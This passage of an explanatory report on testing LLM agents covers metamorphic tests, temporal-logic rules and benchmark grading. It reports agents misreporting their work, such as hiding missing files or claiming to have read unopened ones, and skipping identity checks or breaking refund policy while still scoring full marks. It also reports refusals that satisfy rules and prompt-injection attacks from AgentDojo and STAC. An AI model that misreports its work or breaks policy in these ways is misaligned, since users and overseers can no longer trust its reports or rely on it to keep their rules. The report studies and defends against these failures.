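Chance complicates all these comparisons. Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision with probability 0.9, however the customer words the request. Two runs will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, even though the wording has no effect. These contradictions are real, but repeating the original request would expose them just as well. To tell whether wording matters, the tester must compare the rate of disagreement between reworded requests with the rate between identical ones. Zheng and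 colleagues describe a framework called AgentAssay that allows for chance by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail.

### Stable answers can be worse answers

A model can give stable answers without giving the best ones, as de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues found in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026). They gave seven open models 19 problems from physics, economics and other fields, each in eight versions. One left the problem unchanged. Others paraphrased it, reordered the facts, lengthened or shortened it, or placed it in an academic or business setting. The last added contrasts with alternative scenarios and served as a control, because such contrasts don't strictly preserve the meaning.

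The group used software to convert each solution and a reference solution into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a score near 1 means the texts are very similar. An answer counts as stable if its score differs from the score on the original problem by less than 0.05.

| Model | Similarity to reference solutions | Stable answers |
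| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, but it scored well below Hermes-4-70B, which was stable only about half the time. A company choosing a model by stability alone would have passed over Hermes-4-70B, whose solutions were closest to the reference.

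However, the scores measure similarity, and similar solutions may not be equally correct. A solution that uses the right method but gets the wrong number can closely resemble the reference, while a correct solution in unusual words may not. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have cut off answers from models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

Each model attempted each version only once, with sampling on, so some of the instability is probably chance. Results on the unchanged version could have shown how much, but the stability figures apparently include both the unchanged problem and the control, since they all match counts out of 152 (19 problems times eight versions). The models are supposed to represent agents, but they solved the problems in text without calling tools.

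De Zarzà and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less stable than smaller ones of the same family. Their results support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model scored better than the smaller one on all three of the paper's stability measures, and the Hermes results were mixed.

### Renaming the tools

A tester can also keep the request unchanged and rename the agent's tools. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this in 16 simulated environments, replacing the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols but keeping the detailed description of what each action does. An agent that reads the descriptions should be able to work as before.

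The group wanted to examine a popular training method in which a model learns to imitate recorded runs by a stronger model. Such training can teach a model what the tools do, or merely which words to type. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the names stay the same. These are the success rates of one model, Gemma 3 12B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld:

| | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
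| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 22.5% | 25% | 27% |
| After training | 46% | 31.5% | 13% |

Training doubled the success rate when actions had their original names, but when the names were replaced with symbols, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Trained agents often still tried to call actions by their old names. The effect was largest in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the trained agent AgentLM-14B's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols. Models without this training were mostly stable, though GPT-5-mini's WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols.

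Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, found the same weakness in the smaller AgentLM-7B. Renaming its two WebShop actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5. They then used the metamorphic relation for training, presenting the same task under two sets of names and penalising the model when it gave equivalent actions different probabilities. After this training, the agent scored 76.0 with the synonyms.

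Swapping the names, so that each action's name suggested the other action, reduced the score to zero both before and after the training. Whether the agent is at fault is debatable. An agent that followed the descriptions could still have done the task, but a refund tool labelled "cancel order" would confuse human staff too.

The AgentLM models date from 2023, and Tajdini and colleagues used no model with more than nine billion parameters. These results show how fine-tuning on one set of names can affect a small model, but they are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

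### Robots that take the long way round

Metamorphic tests can also detect inefficiency. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested embodied agents, which control a robot body, in simulated homes. The robot has to find an object, and a test that checked only for success would pass it however long it wandered. Nobody knows the shortest route in advance, but testers can compare routes. In one case the robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when the testers gave it an intermediate goal to visit on the way, so its first route was longer than necessary.

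The relation behind this test is that a detour through B can't be shorter than the best route from A to C:

C(A→B) + C(B→C) ≥ C(A→C)

C stands for both the number of steps and the destination. In their other tests, Wu and colleagues replaced one action halfway through the run, narrowed the robot's field of view, or changed the lighting and materials in the room. None of these changes should lead to a shorter route if the original was the shortest possible.

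Unlike with the refund agent, a contradiction between the robot's two runs shows which one is wrong. The shorter run also ends at the original target, which proves that the longer run wasn't the best possible.

Wu and colleagues tested four planning models and found violations in 31.9% of cases on average, and in 67.2% for the worst combination of model and test. A violation proves that a shorter route existed, but the robot may have had no way of knowing about it, so these figures aren't rates of bad decisions. The robot doesn't know where the object is and has to search for it with a camera, and a detour may take it past the right door by luck. In another case, dimmer light cut the trip to a bed from 149 steps to 44, apparently because the bed stood out better from its background.

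### Questions nobody can answer

The argument from contradiction is most valuable when even experts can't supply the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed it for models that outperform people at a task. The method uses conditions P and Q such that, whenever inputs satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q, even if those answers are unknown. If the model's answers to such inputs violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win without doing so.

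Fluri and colleagues ran their main test on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. It plays far better than any human, so no grandmaster can reliably correct its evaluation of a position. But anyone who knows the rules can see that some positions are equivalent. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board should not change the evaluation. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. Fluri and colleagues also swapped the two players' pieces, and checked whether Leela's evaluation of a position stayed consistent after its recommended move.

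Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The group rotated or mirrored 200,000 random positions without pawns, and the new ratings differed from the originals by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Small differences aren't blunders, because a rating such as 0.3 already reflects uncertainty about whether perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. But some of the large differences were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it put Black's chance at 0%.

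The group also tested language models that were far from superhuman, on questions whose answers are hard to check. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo forecast that sporting records would get worse in later years, which is impossible for a record. When asked to make bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail if the defendant had committed more crimes.

Fluri and colleagues mainly used relations that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors. They call this favouring soundness over completeness, though Barr and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

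More computing power made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Searching eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The testers found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random sampling of positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have produced the largest contradictions so far.

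## Checking each run against written rules: invariants

Metamorphic tests need at least two runs and find a fault only when the results conflict. If the refund agent pays every customer before verifying who they are, the payment records will match no matter how the customer words the request. The invariant "No refund before a successful identity check" exposes this fault in a single run.

### The case for checking the procedure

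Many advocates of invariants come from formal verification, which uses logic to check whether systems meet exact specifications. They argue that an agent that breaks a rule has failed even if its answer is right. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that skips a required check for contraindications, the conditions that make a treatment unsafe. Its recommendation may be right only because the patient happened to have none. In that case, a test that checks only results would pass the agent.

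A tester can write an invariant once and apply it to every refund without knowing what any of them should have been. A program that compares a trace with an exact rule returns the same verdict every time, whereas an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's work) may not. The program is also fast. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) reports that its checker takes orders of magnitude less time per tool call than the alternatives tested. The shop can therefore use the same rule to grade last month's traces and to stop a bad refund before paying it.

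### Rules about results, calls and order

The simplest invariants concern the end state. For every order o, the shop might require

Σ refunds(o) ≤ price paid(o)

A program can check this from the payment records alone. The check would catch an agent that refunds the same kettle twice, but not one that refunds $10 instead of $40.

Other invariants apply to a single tool call. A precondition must hold just before the call, and a postcondition just after it. For a refund, the precondition could be that the goods arrived within the last 30 days, and the postcondition could be that the payment records show the amount the agent entered.

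*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a precondition from the shop in τ-bench, where refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but tried to send the refund to PayPal. A program that checks the precondition can block the call.

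A rule may also depend on something outside the agent's control. Xiao and colleagues therefore divide each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, a rule might assume that a policy service supplies valid refund limits and guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the service fails, the checker reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

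Rules about order, such as the one on identity checks, are harder to write down because they concern several steps at once.

### "No refund before identity is verified" as a formula

Temporal logic adds statements about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977, for traces that never end. Agents' runs do end, so Xiao and colleagues use a version for finite traces, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi published in 2013. It treats a trace as a row of positions, one for each action by the agent. At each position a basic statement, such as "the agent issues a refund", is either true or false. The operators combine these statements:

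| Symbol | Meaning | When it is true at a given position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false there |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | At least one of them is true there |
| φ → ψ | if φ, then ψ | φ is false there, or ψ is true |
| X φ | next φ | There is a next position, and φ is true at it |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true there or at some later position |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true there and at every later position |
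| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true there or later, and φ is true at every position before that |

Let r stand for "the agent issues a refund" and v for "an identity check succeeds". The rule is then

(¬r U v) ∨ G ¬r

The left half means no refund occurs until an identity check succeeds. On its own it would be too strict, because "until" requires the check to happen eventually, so a run in which a customer only asks how long the return period is would trigger a false alarm. The right half prevents this by accepting runs that contain no refund.

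The checking program starts at the beginning of the trace and updates its verdict after each action. Here it checks the good run from the start of the report:

| Step | Action | r | v | Verdict so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Looks up order 4417 | false | false | Satisfied for now |
| 2 | Verifies the customer, and the code matches | false | true | Satisfied for good |
| 3 | Issues a refund of $40 | true | false | Satisfied for good |
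| 4 | Tells the customer | false | false | Satisfied for good |

If the agent pays too early, the verdicts are different:

| Step | Action | r | v | Verdict so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Looks up order 4417 | false | false | Satisfied for now |
| 2 | Issues a refund of $40 | true | false | Broken for good |
| 3 | Verifies the customer, and the code matches | false | true | Broken for good |
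| 4 | Tells the customer | false | false | Broken for good |

The identity check in step 3 comes too late to repair the run. The program only has to store which of the three verdicts it has reached for this rule, so checking the rule takes almost no computation. Computer scientists call such a program a finite automaton, and software can build one from any LTLf formula.

A program can't give a final verdict on some rules until the run is over. Let t mean "the agent tells the customer about the refund". The rule G(r → F t) requires such a message with or after every refund. If the message doesn't come with the refund, the rule is broken until the agent sends it. The program can block a refund that comes too early, but it can only report a missing message at the end of the run.

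The identity formula also has a hole, because v doesn't specify whose identity the agent verified. An agent that verifies Ann and then refunds Bob's order would pass. A better version ties the two events together. For every order x,

G(refund(x) → O verified(owner(x)))

Here O means "now or at some earlier position". Kamath and colleagues include this link in their rule for reading order details, which requires that the agent has already looked up a customer successfully and that this customer owns the order.

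### Generating inputs that break a rule

An invariant can catch a fault only if some run triggers that fault. Property-based testing automates the search for such runs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the technique with QuickCheck, a tool they published in 2000 for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a property that should always hold and a generator that produces random inputs. The tool runs the program on hundreds of these inputs and looks for one that breaks the property.

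For the refund agent, the property could be that refunds never exceed the price paid. The generator could vary the goods, prices, delivery dates and customers' requests.

A random input that breaks the property is often long and confusing. The tool therefore shrinks it: it removes one part at a time, runs the test again, and keeps the removal if the property still fails. Suppose the agent paid out too much in a long conversation about a kettle ($40), a toaster and a lamp:

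| Part removed | Refunds for the kettle | Rule on total refunds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toaster and lamp | $65 | Still broken | Leave them out |
| A question about delivery times | $65 | Still broken | Leave it out |
| A request for $25 off because of a scratch | $40 | Satisfied | Put it back |
| The request to return the kettle | $25 | Satisfied | Put it back |

In the remaining conversation, the customer gets $25 back for a scratch, then returns the kettle and gets the full $40. A developer can see at once that the agent ignores earlier partial refunds.

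Shrinking is harder for agents than for ordinary programs because the same input may not fail every time. If the agent makes this mistake in 30% of runs, a single rerun of a simplified conversation will miss it 70% of the time, and the tool will put back a part it could have left out. Ten reruns reduce that risk to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, but each one requires running the agent and restoring the simulated shop.

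### Agents that succeed while breaking rules

The argument for invariants matters in practice only if agents often reach the right result in the wrong way. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) looked for such cases in 424 traces from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from the agent's instructions and judge whether each trace follows them.

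Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned full marks from the benchmark, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. That figure makes the agent look worse than it was, because 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex found in Claude's traces were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but it rarely hurts anyone. In 11 cases the agent did arithmetic itself when it should have used a calculator tool. The most worrying violations came from another model, o4-mini, which in seven cases changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity.

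Some of the alarms aren't based on a written rule. AgentPex also has the language model predict which steps a task requires, and it marks down agents that deviate from them. In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate flight bookings, and it did. AgentPex flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again to confirm the cancellation, which is a sensible precaution but came from the predicted plan.

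The group checked 13 of the alleged violations by hand and found no false alarms. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 20%. The three models are also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

Elkoussy and Perez tested newer models and did without a judge. Their agents followed set procedures, with branches and loops, using tools that perform simple arithmetic. AgentLTL, their rule language, extends temporal logic with variables for things like file names. Each rule κᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the compliance score of a trace is

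C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If an agent breaks one rule of weight 3 and satisfies two of weight 1, its score is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance score | Checks on overall order passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% |
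| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% |

Answer accuracy and adherence to procedure need to be measured separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always found the right answer but seldom called the tools in the prescribed order, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure better than DeepSeek but got most of its answers wrong.

The benchmark shows that agents often depart from a procedure, but not how much these departures matter. A program derived the rules for each task from a single reference run, and rules on the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the total weight. An agent that makes several calls at once can therefore lose many points even if the result is unaffected. Such departures do no harm in arithmetic exercises, but issuing a refund before an identity check could.

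### Stopping a forbidden call

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, applies their rules while the agent works, checking each tool call before it takes effect. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate another one. On tasks from τ-bench, Agent-C raised the share of runs that complied with the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C never executes a call that breaks one of its rules. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so the rules didn't make the agents less useful.

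Elkoussy and Perez had more mixed results. When they blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let the agent go ahead if it insisted, compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two. Under a stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, three models complied less than they did with no enforcement, because an agent can't recover from a mistake once its run is over. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping halfway through a transaction can cause damage. For example, if the shop's software halts the agent after it has cancelled an order but before it has paid the refund, the customer has neither the kettle nor the money.

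*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that companies publish for agents to use. Its main example is software for a self-driving car. The agent estimates how the camera moved between two video frames and uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before any later step uses it, but the agent checks only the format of the final output. The output passes this check but may still mislabel a pedestrian as background.

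VIGIL catches this by tracking each intermediate result through the trace. It gives the recorded facts and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies the conflicting statements, which the tester can use to find the call that broke the rule.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs that they had labelled as violating or compliant. It flagged 95.8% of the violating runs (recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were correct (precision). They then examined 216 runs with published skills from NVIDIA, Databricks and other organisations and confirmed violations in 34.

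One of those cases exposed a defect in the way NVIDIA's specification fits its skills together, and the maintainer acknowledged it. An alarm can therefore mean that the rules need fixing rather than the agent. Incomplete rules can also miss an agent's mistake. If the shop's identity rules never mention who owns the order, an agent can satisfy all of them and still refund the wrong person.

### What the trace has to record

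A rule that requires approval is useless if the record of a run doesn't include approvals. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found this problem in recorded runs from two security benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that the agent reads. STAC contains attacks whose steps look harmless individually. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data or sending money. They checked the recorded runs against these rules with an existing program, MonPoly.

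The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so the rule "No payment without approval" flagged every payment. In the banking tasks, it caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The group admits that a simple list of forbidden words would have given the same results.

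The checker can also miss a failure. In one of the STAC attacks, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes the entry. The software that prepares the trace counts the "confirm_for_deletion" call as an approval, so the deletion satisfies the rule. In another attack, the agent exports data with no approval anywhere in the trace, and MonPoly flags the export.

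The logic worked as intended. Two other monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC. The errors arose earlier, in the step that turns raw tool calls into statements like "approved". The group had originally treated any tool with "ack" (for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval, which wrongly included tools for the messaging service Slack. Before they corrected this and a similar mistake, the rules caught only 61.6% of the successful AgentDojo attacks.

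When the traces held more detail, a rule could check where a payee's details came from, which separated attacks from ordinary payments better. But an attacker could defeat a simple version of this rule by planting one line of text, which worked on 94–99% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. The group closed this gap by accepting the details only from the lookup that had produced them.

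VIGIL also depends on complete records. If an agent starts a script that does the damage internally, the trace contains only the call that started the script.

### A rule for unreported obstacles

A written rule could catch a failure found in OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often omitted known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this happened in two tests and gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

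Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up the first quarter's sales from three monthly files, and the file for March is missing. The agent adds up January and February and presents the total as the figure for the quarter. The following rule would catch it. For every item x that the task requires,

G((blocked(x) ∧ ¬F obtained(x)) → F disclosed(x))

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the agent fails to get x and doesn't get it later, it must tell the user. The middle part prevents a false alarm when the agent finds the March file in another folder. In the manager's case, the rule is provisionally broken when the tool returns "file not found", and the verdict becomes final when the agent delivers its report without mentioning March.

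However, an agent that never tries to open the March file is never blocked, so it satisfies the rule. This gap matters because agents often skip files they were asked to read. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their final reports with the transcripts. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some of the requested files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. In runs with such false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

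A simpler rule covers both failures. For every file x that the user asked for,

F obtained(x) ∨ F disclosed(x)

An invariant can require the agent either to read the file or to admit that it didn't. Based on figures from NolanSmyth and colleagues, more than half of their runs would break this rule.

A program can tell from the trace whether the agent opened a file. Checking the admission is harder, because a search for "march.csv" in the report would also match the sentence "I added up january.csv, february.csv and march.csv", which is the false claim the rule should catch. A person or an LLM judge has to read the report. In a large test it will usually be an LLM judge, which can make mistakes.

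### Who writes the rules

Elkoussy and Perez concede that their method replaces the work of preparing an answer key with the work of writing rules. In a real company, people who know the business would have to write those rules, and few shop managers can read temporal logic. Even the phrase "within 30 days of delivery" is too vague for a program, because it doesn't specify whether the thirtieth day counts or which time zone applies.

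Language models can help translate written policies into rules. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can do this for Agent-C, and VIGIL also starts from the skills' written documentation. In a small check by Sharma and colleagues, nine out of ten extracted rules matched the agent's instructions, and the tenth had lost a condition. Losing a condition can be serious. If "No refunds after 30 days unless the item is faulty" becomes "No refunds after 30 days", the checker will raise an alarm or block the payment when the agent correctly refunds a faulty kettle on day 40.

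Experts make such mistakes too, and two of the rules printed in the paper by Kamath and colleagues seem to contain one each. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and zip code, but the formal rule accepts only the email lookup, so it would block an agent that correctly used the name and zip code. The refund policy allows refunds to a gift card already in the customer's account, but the formal rule only checks whether the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", so a refund to a stranger's gift card would pass unless something else stops it.

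Other rules can't be written as formulas. The airline agent's instructions in τ²-bench forbid subjective comments. After cancelling Sophia's duplicate flights, the agent remarked that her itinerary now made more sense, and AgentPex counted this as a violation. Another reader might call the remark a plain description of a schedule without overlapping flights. Checking such a rule takes a judge, so the check loses the exactness that made invariants attractive. Sharma and colleagues judged each trace only once and didn't measure how often the verdicts would change on a second reading. AgentPex also took over two minutes and spent about two cents on each trace, which is cheap for an audit but too slow to run before every refund.

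### Wrongs that break no rule

An agent that refuses every request never pays a refund too early, and it satisfies every other rule of the form "never do A before B" because it never does A. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this problem when they asked agents where certain functions were defined in 16 collections of code. Their rule required every file name and identifier in the answer to appear in some tool result, so that agents could not answer from memory. When they instructed the agents to rely only on retrieved evidence, more answers satisfied the rule, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which name no files and so leave nothing to check. The shop can guard against this by adding rules that require action, for instance that every verified customer with a valid return gets a refund by the end of the run.

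The error about sale items is harder to catch, because the agent skips no step and calls no forbidden tool. A rule could catch it only if it contained the correct policy on sale items, and whoever wrote the rule would have to anticipate the question.

Defenders of invariants can reply that the rules don't have to be complete at the start, because each failure someone discovers can become a new rule. Once a customer complains about the sale items, the shop can forbid any message saying that they are not returnable. The check will then catch that error every time. The shop can also run the new rule over last year's traces, with almost no extra work, to find other customers who got the wrong answer. And it can test the rule on runs known to be good, to see whether it raises false alarms.

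The reply is convincing for failures that recur, but the list of rules can become long. AgentPex extracted 104 rules on conduct and workflow from the materials for the airline agent alone, and a list that grows with every complaint will eventually contradict itself. For example, one rule may require refunds to go to the original card while another forbids payments to closed accounts, which leaves no permitted way to refund a customer whose card has expired. Xiao and colleagues check their rules for such conflicts before using them.

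New rules also come too late to help the first customer affected. The rule about sale items will not catch an agent that invents a ban on returning opened boxes, and the shop will learn of that ban only if a customer doubts it enough to complain.

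## Comparing results with known correct outcomes: ground truth

In the simplest form of ground-truth evaluation, a tester who knows the shop's policy on opened boxes asks the agent about them and compares its answer with the policy. The tester can then find the invented ban before any customer does.

### An agent that follows another shop's policy

Suppose the agent consistently applies a competitor's 14-day return policy instead of the correct 30-day one, so it wrongly refuses every return made between day 15 and day 30. It still gives the same answer however customers word the question. It accepts a return after 12 days and refuses one after 45, so it passes metamorphic tests built on those dates. It also verifies every customer and never pays a refund after day 30, so it breaks none of the rules about what an agent mustn't do.

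Cases like this are the best argument for ground truth. An invariant such as "Every verified customer who returns goods within 30 days gets a refund" would catch the agent's error, but whoever wrote that rule had already established the ground truth. On this view, every other test is a partial substitute for ground truth that testers use when they can't get it.

With ground truth, the shop can also measure the agent's error rate. Contradictions between runs give only a minimum for that rate, and a count of broken rules doesn't show how many customers got the wrong result.

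The argument is sound for results. But a comparison can only reveal mistakes in what the tester compares, which for an agent is often much less than everything it did.

### Four forms of ground truth

| Form | Example for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Reference answer | The return period is 30 days |
| Required end state | One refund of $40 on order 4417, and no other change to the records |
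| Executable test | A program that checks whether the customer has received $40 |
| Expert's verdict | The support manager reads the trace and decides whether a voucher was acceptable |

A reference answer suits questions with one short answer. A required end state is stricter, because any unexpected change to the records counts as a failure. An executable test checks only the conditions that matter, so the agent can meet them in different ways. Testers of coding agents rely on such tests because they can run the repaired program. Gupta used one to check whether Bob had a confirmed seat. Experts can judge cases that no other form covers, but they are slow and expensive.

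### How τ-bench grades a run

*τ-bench* compares an agent's results with a required end state and a few reference answers. Its simulated shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a policy document sets out what the agent may do. For example, the agent can process only one return or exchange for each delivered order.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The test then runs as follows:

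1. The software loads the starting database and gives the agent the policy and the tools.
2. A second language model plays Davis. It sees Davis's instructions but not the agent's tool calls, and the agent sees neither the instructions nor the answer key.
3. The two exchange messages, and the agent calls tools, until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the correct one. The only change should be the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to Davis's credit card.
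5. The program searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts Davis asked about.

The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the databases are identical and r_output is 1 if the messages contain all the required information. Otherwise they are 0. The conversation can take any course, and the agent can look things up in any order.

This method is fair only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. The designers therefore drafted each task, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the trace and removed any ambiguity they found. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the ones the agent rarely or never completed. This makes the test objective, but it excludes requests with several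 acceptable outcomes, like the one from the angry customer whose parcel arrived 31 days ago.

### What the final database does not show

The designers admit that full marks may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. In their example, the policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but the agent processes the return without getting it. The final database is the same either way. Sharma and colleagues found many such violations in runs with full marks.

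Some misconduct doesn't change the database, such as opening a stranger's order and reading out the address. Refusals are also hard to grade, because the correct end state is the same as the starting state. An agent that correctly refuses a 45-day-old return passes even if it gives a false reason, such as "kettles are not returnable."

Searching for the required amounts catches few false statements. If the agent told Davis that the exchange would save $54.04 and the return $41.64, the test would pass because both numbers appear. It would also pass if the agent gave the right amounts and then falsely promised the refund within the hour.

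An agent can even pass without knowing the policy. When the designers removed the policy document from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Common sense was enough for most of the shop tasks that GPT-4o could do. A shop that writes its own tests should therefore include many cases where its policy differs from what most shops do.

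The successor, *τ²-bench* (2025), lets testers add other checks. One uses a judge to decide whether the conversation satisfies a plain-language statement, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Another requires every action in the reference solution to appear in the trace, so it fails an agent that solves the problem in a different way.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) assesses an agent's tool calls without prescribing a solution. For each of its 191 long tasks, people drew up a graph of all the evidence an agent might legitimately need. A tool call gets credit if it obtains some of that evidence or prepares the way for a call that does. The paper uses these graphs to measure efficiency, but they also extend ground truth from the result to the steps before it.

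### Breaking things on purpose

Writing tasks by hand is slow, so τ²-bench generates them in bulk for its telecoms company from small problems. Each problem has a function that causes it, a function that fixes it, and a test of whether it is fixed. For example, one function switches a simulated phone to airplane mode, another switches airplane mode off, and the test checks whether the phone has service.

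A program combines these small problems into larger ones. It checks that the fixes together make all the tests pass, and that the task remains unsolved until the last fix. The program made 2,285 tasks from fifteen groups of small problems, and the designers selected 114 of them. Nobody had to work out the answers, because the program had caused every problem. The shop could do the same by setting a kettle's delivery date to 12 or 45 days ago.

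The simulated customer is a weak point in such tests. If it misreports what its phone shows, a good agent may fail. In τ²-bench, the customer operates the simulated phone through tools, so it has less room to invent what the phone shows. τ²-bench reports errors by the simulated customer in 16% of cases, including critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in the older shop tasks. *T1-Bench* (2026) keeps the same basic design, with simulated customers, written policies and fixed data.

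### Expert review of live runs

Simulated customers may not ask what real ones ask, so to learn how the agent does in practice, the shop can draw 200 of last month's runs at random and have the support manager review them. The manager should use the order records and the policy to decide what the right result was, preferably before looking at what the agent did. Reviewing only the runs that led to complaints would miss customers who believed a wrong answer.

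Suppose the manager finds 6 wrong results in 200. The estimated error rate is 3%, but another 200 runs would probably give a different figure. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. Edwin Wilson's method from 1927 works well for small rates. It keeps every possible true rate p that is compatible with the observed rate p̂, in the sense that

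|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.03 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month, between 140 and 640 results could plausibly be wrong.

The upper limit on the error rate is easier to work out when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of drawing 300 correct runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so an agent with no errors in 300 reviewed runs may still fail one customer in a hundred. Statisticians approximate this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of runs reviewed.

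### Finding rare failures

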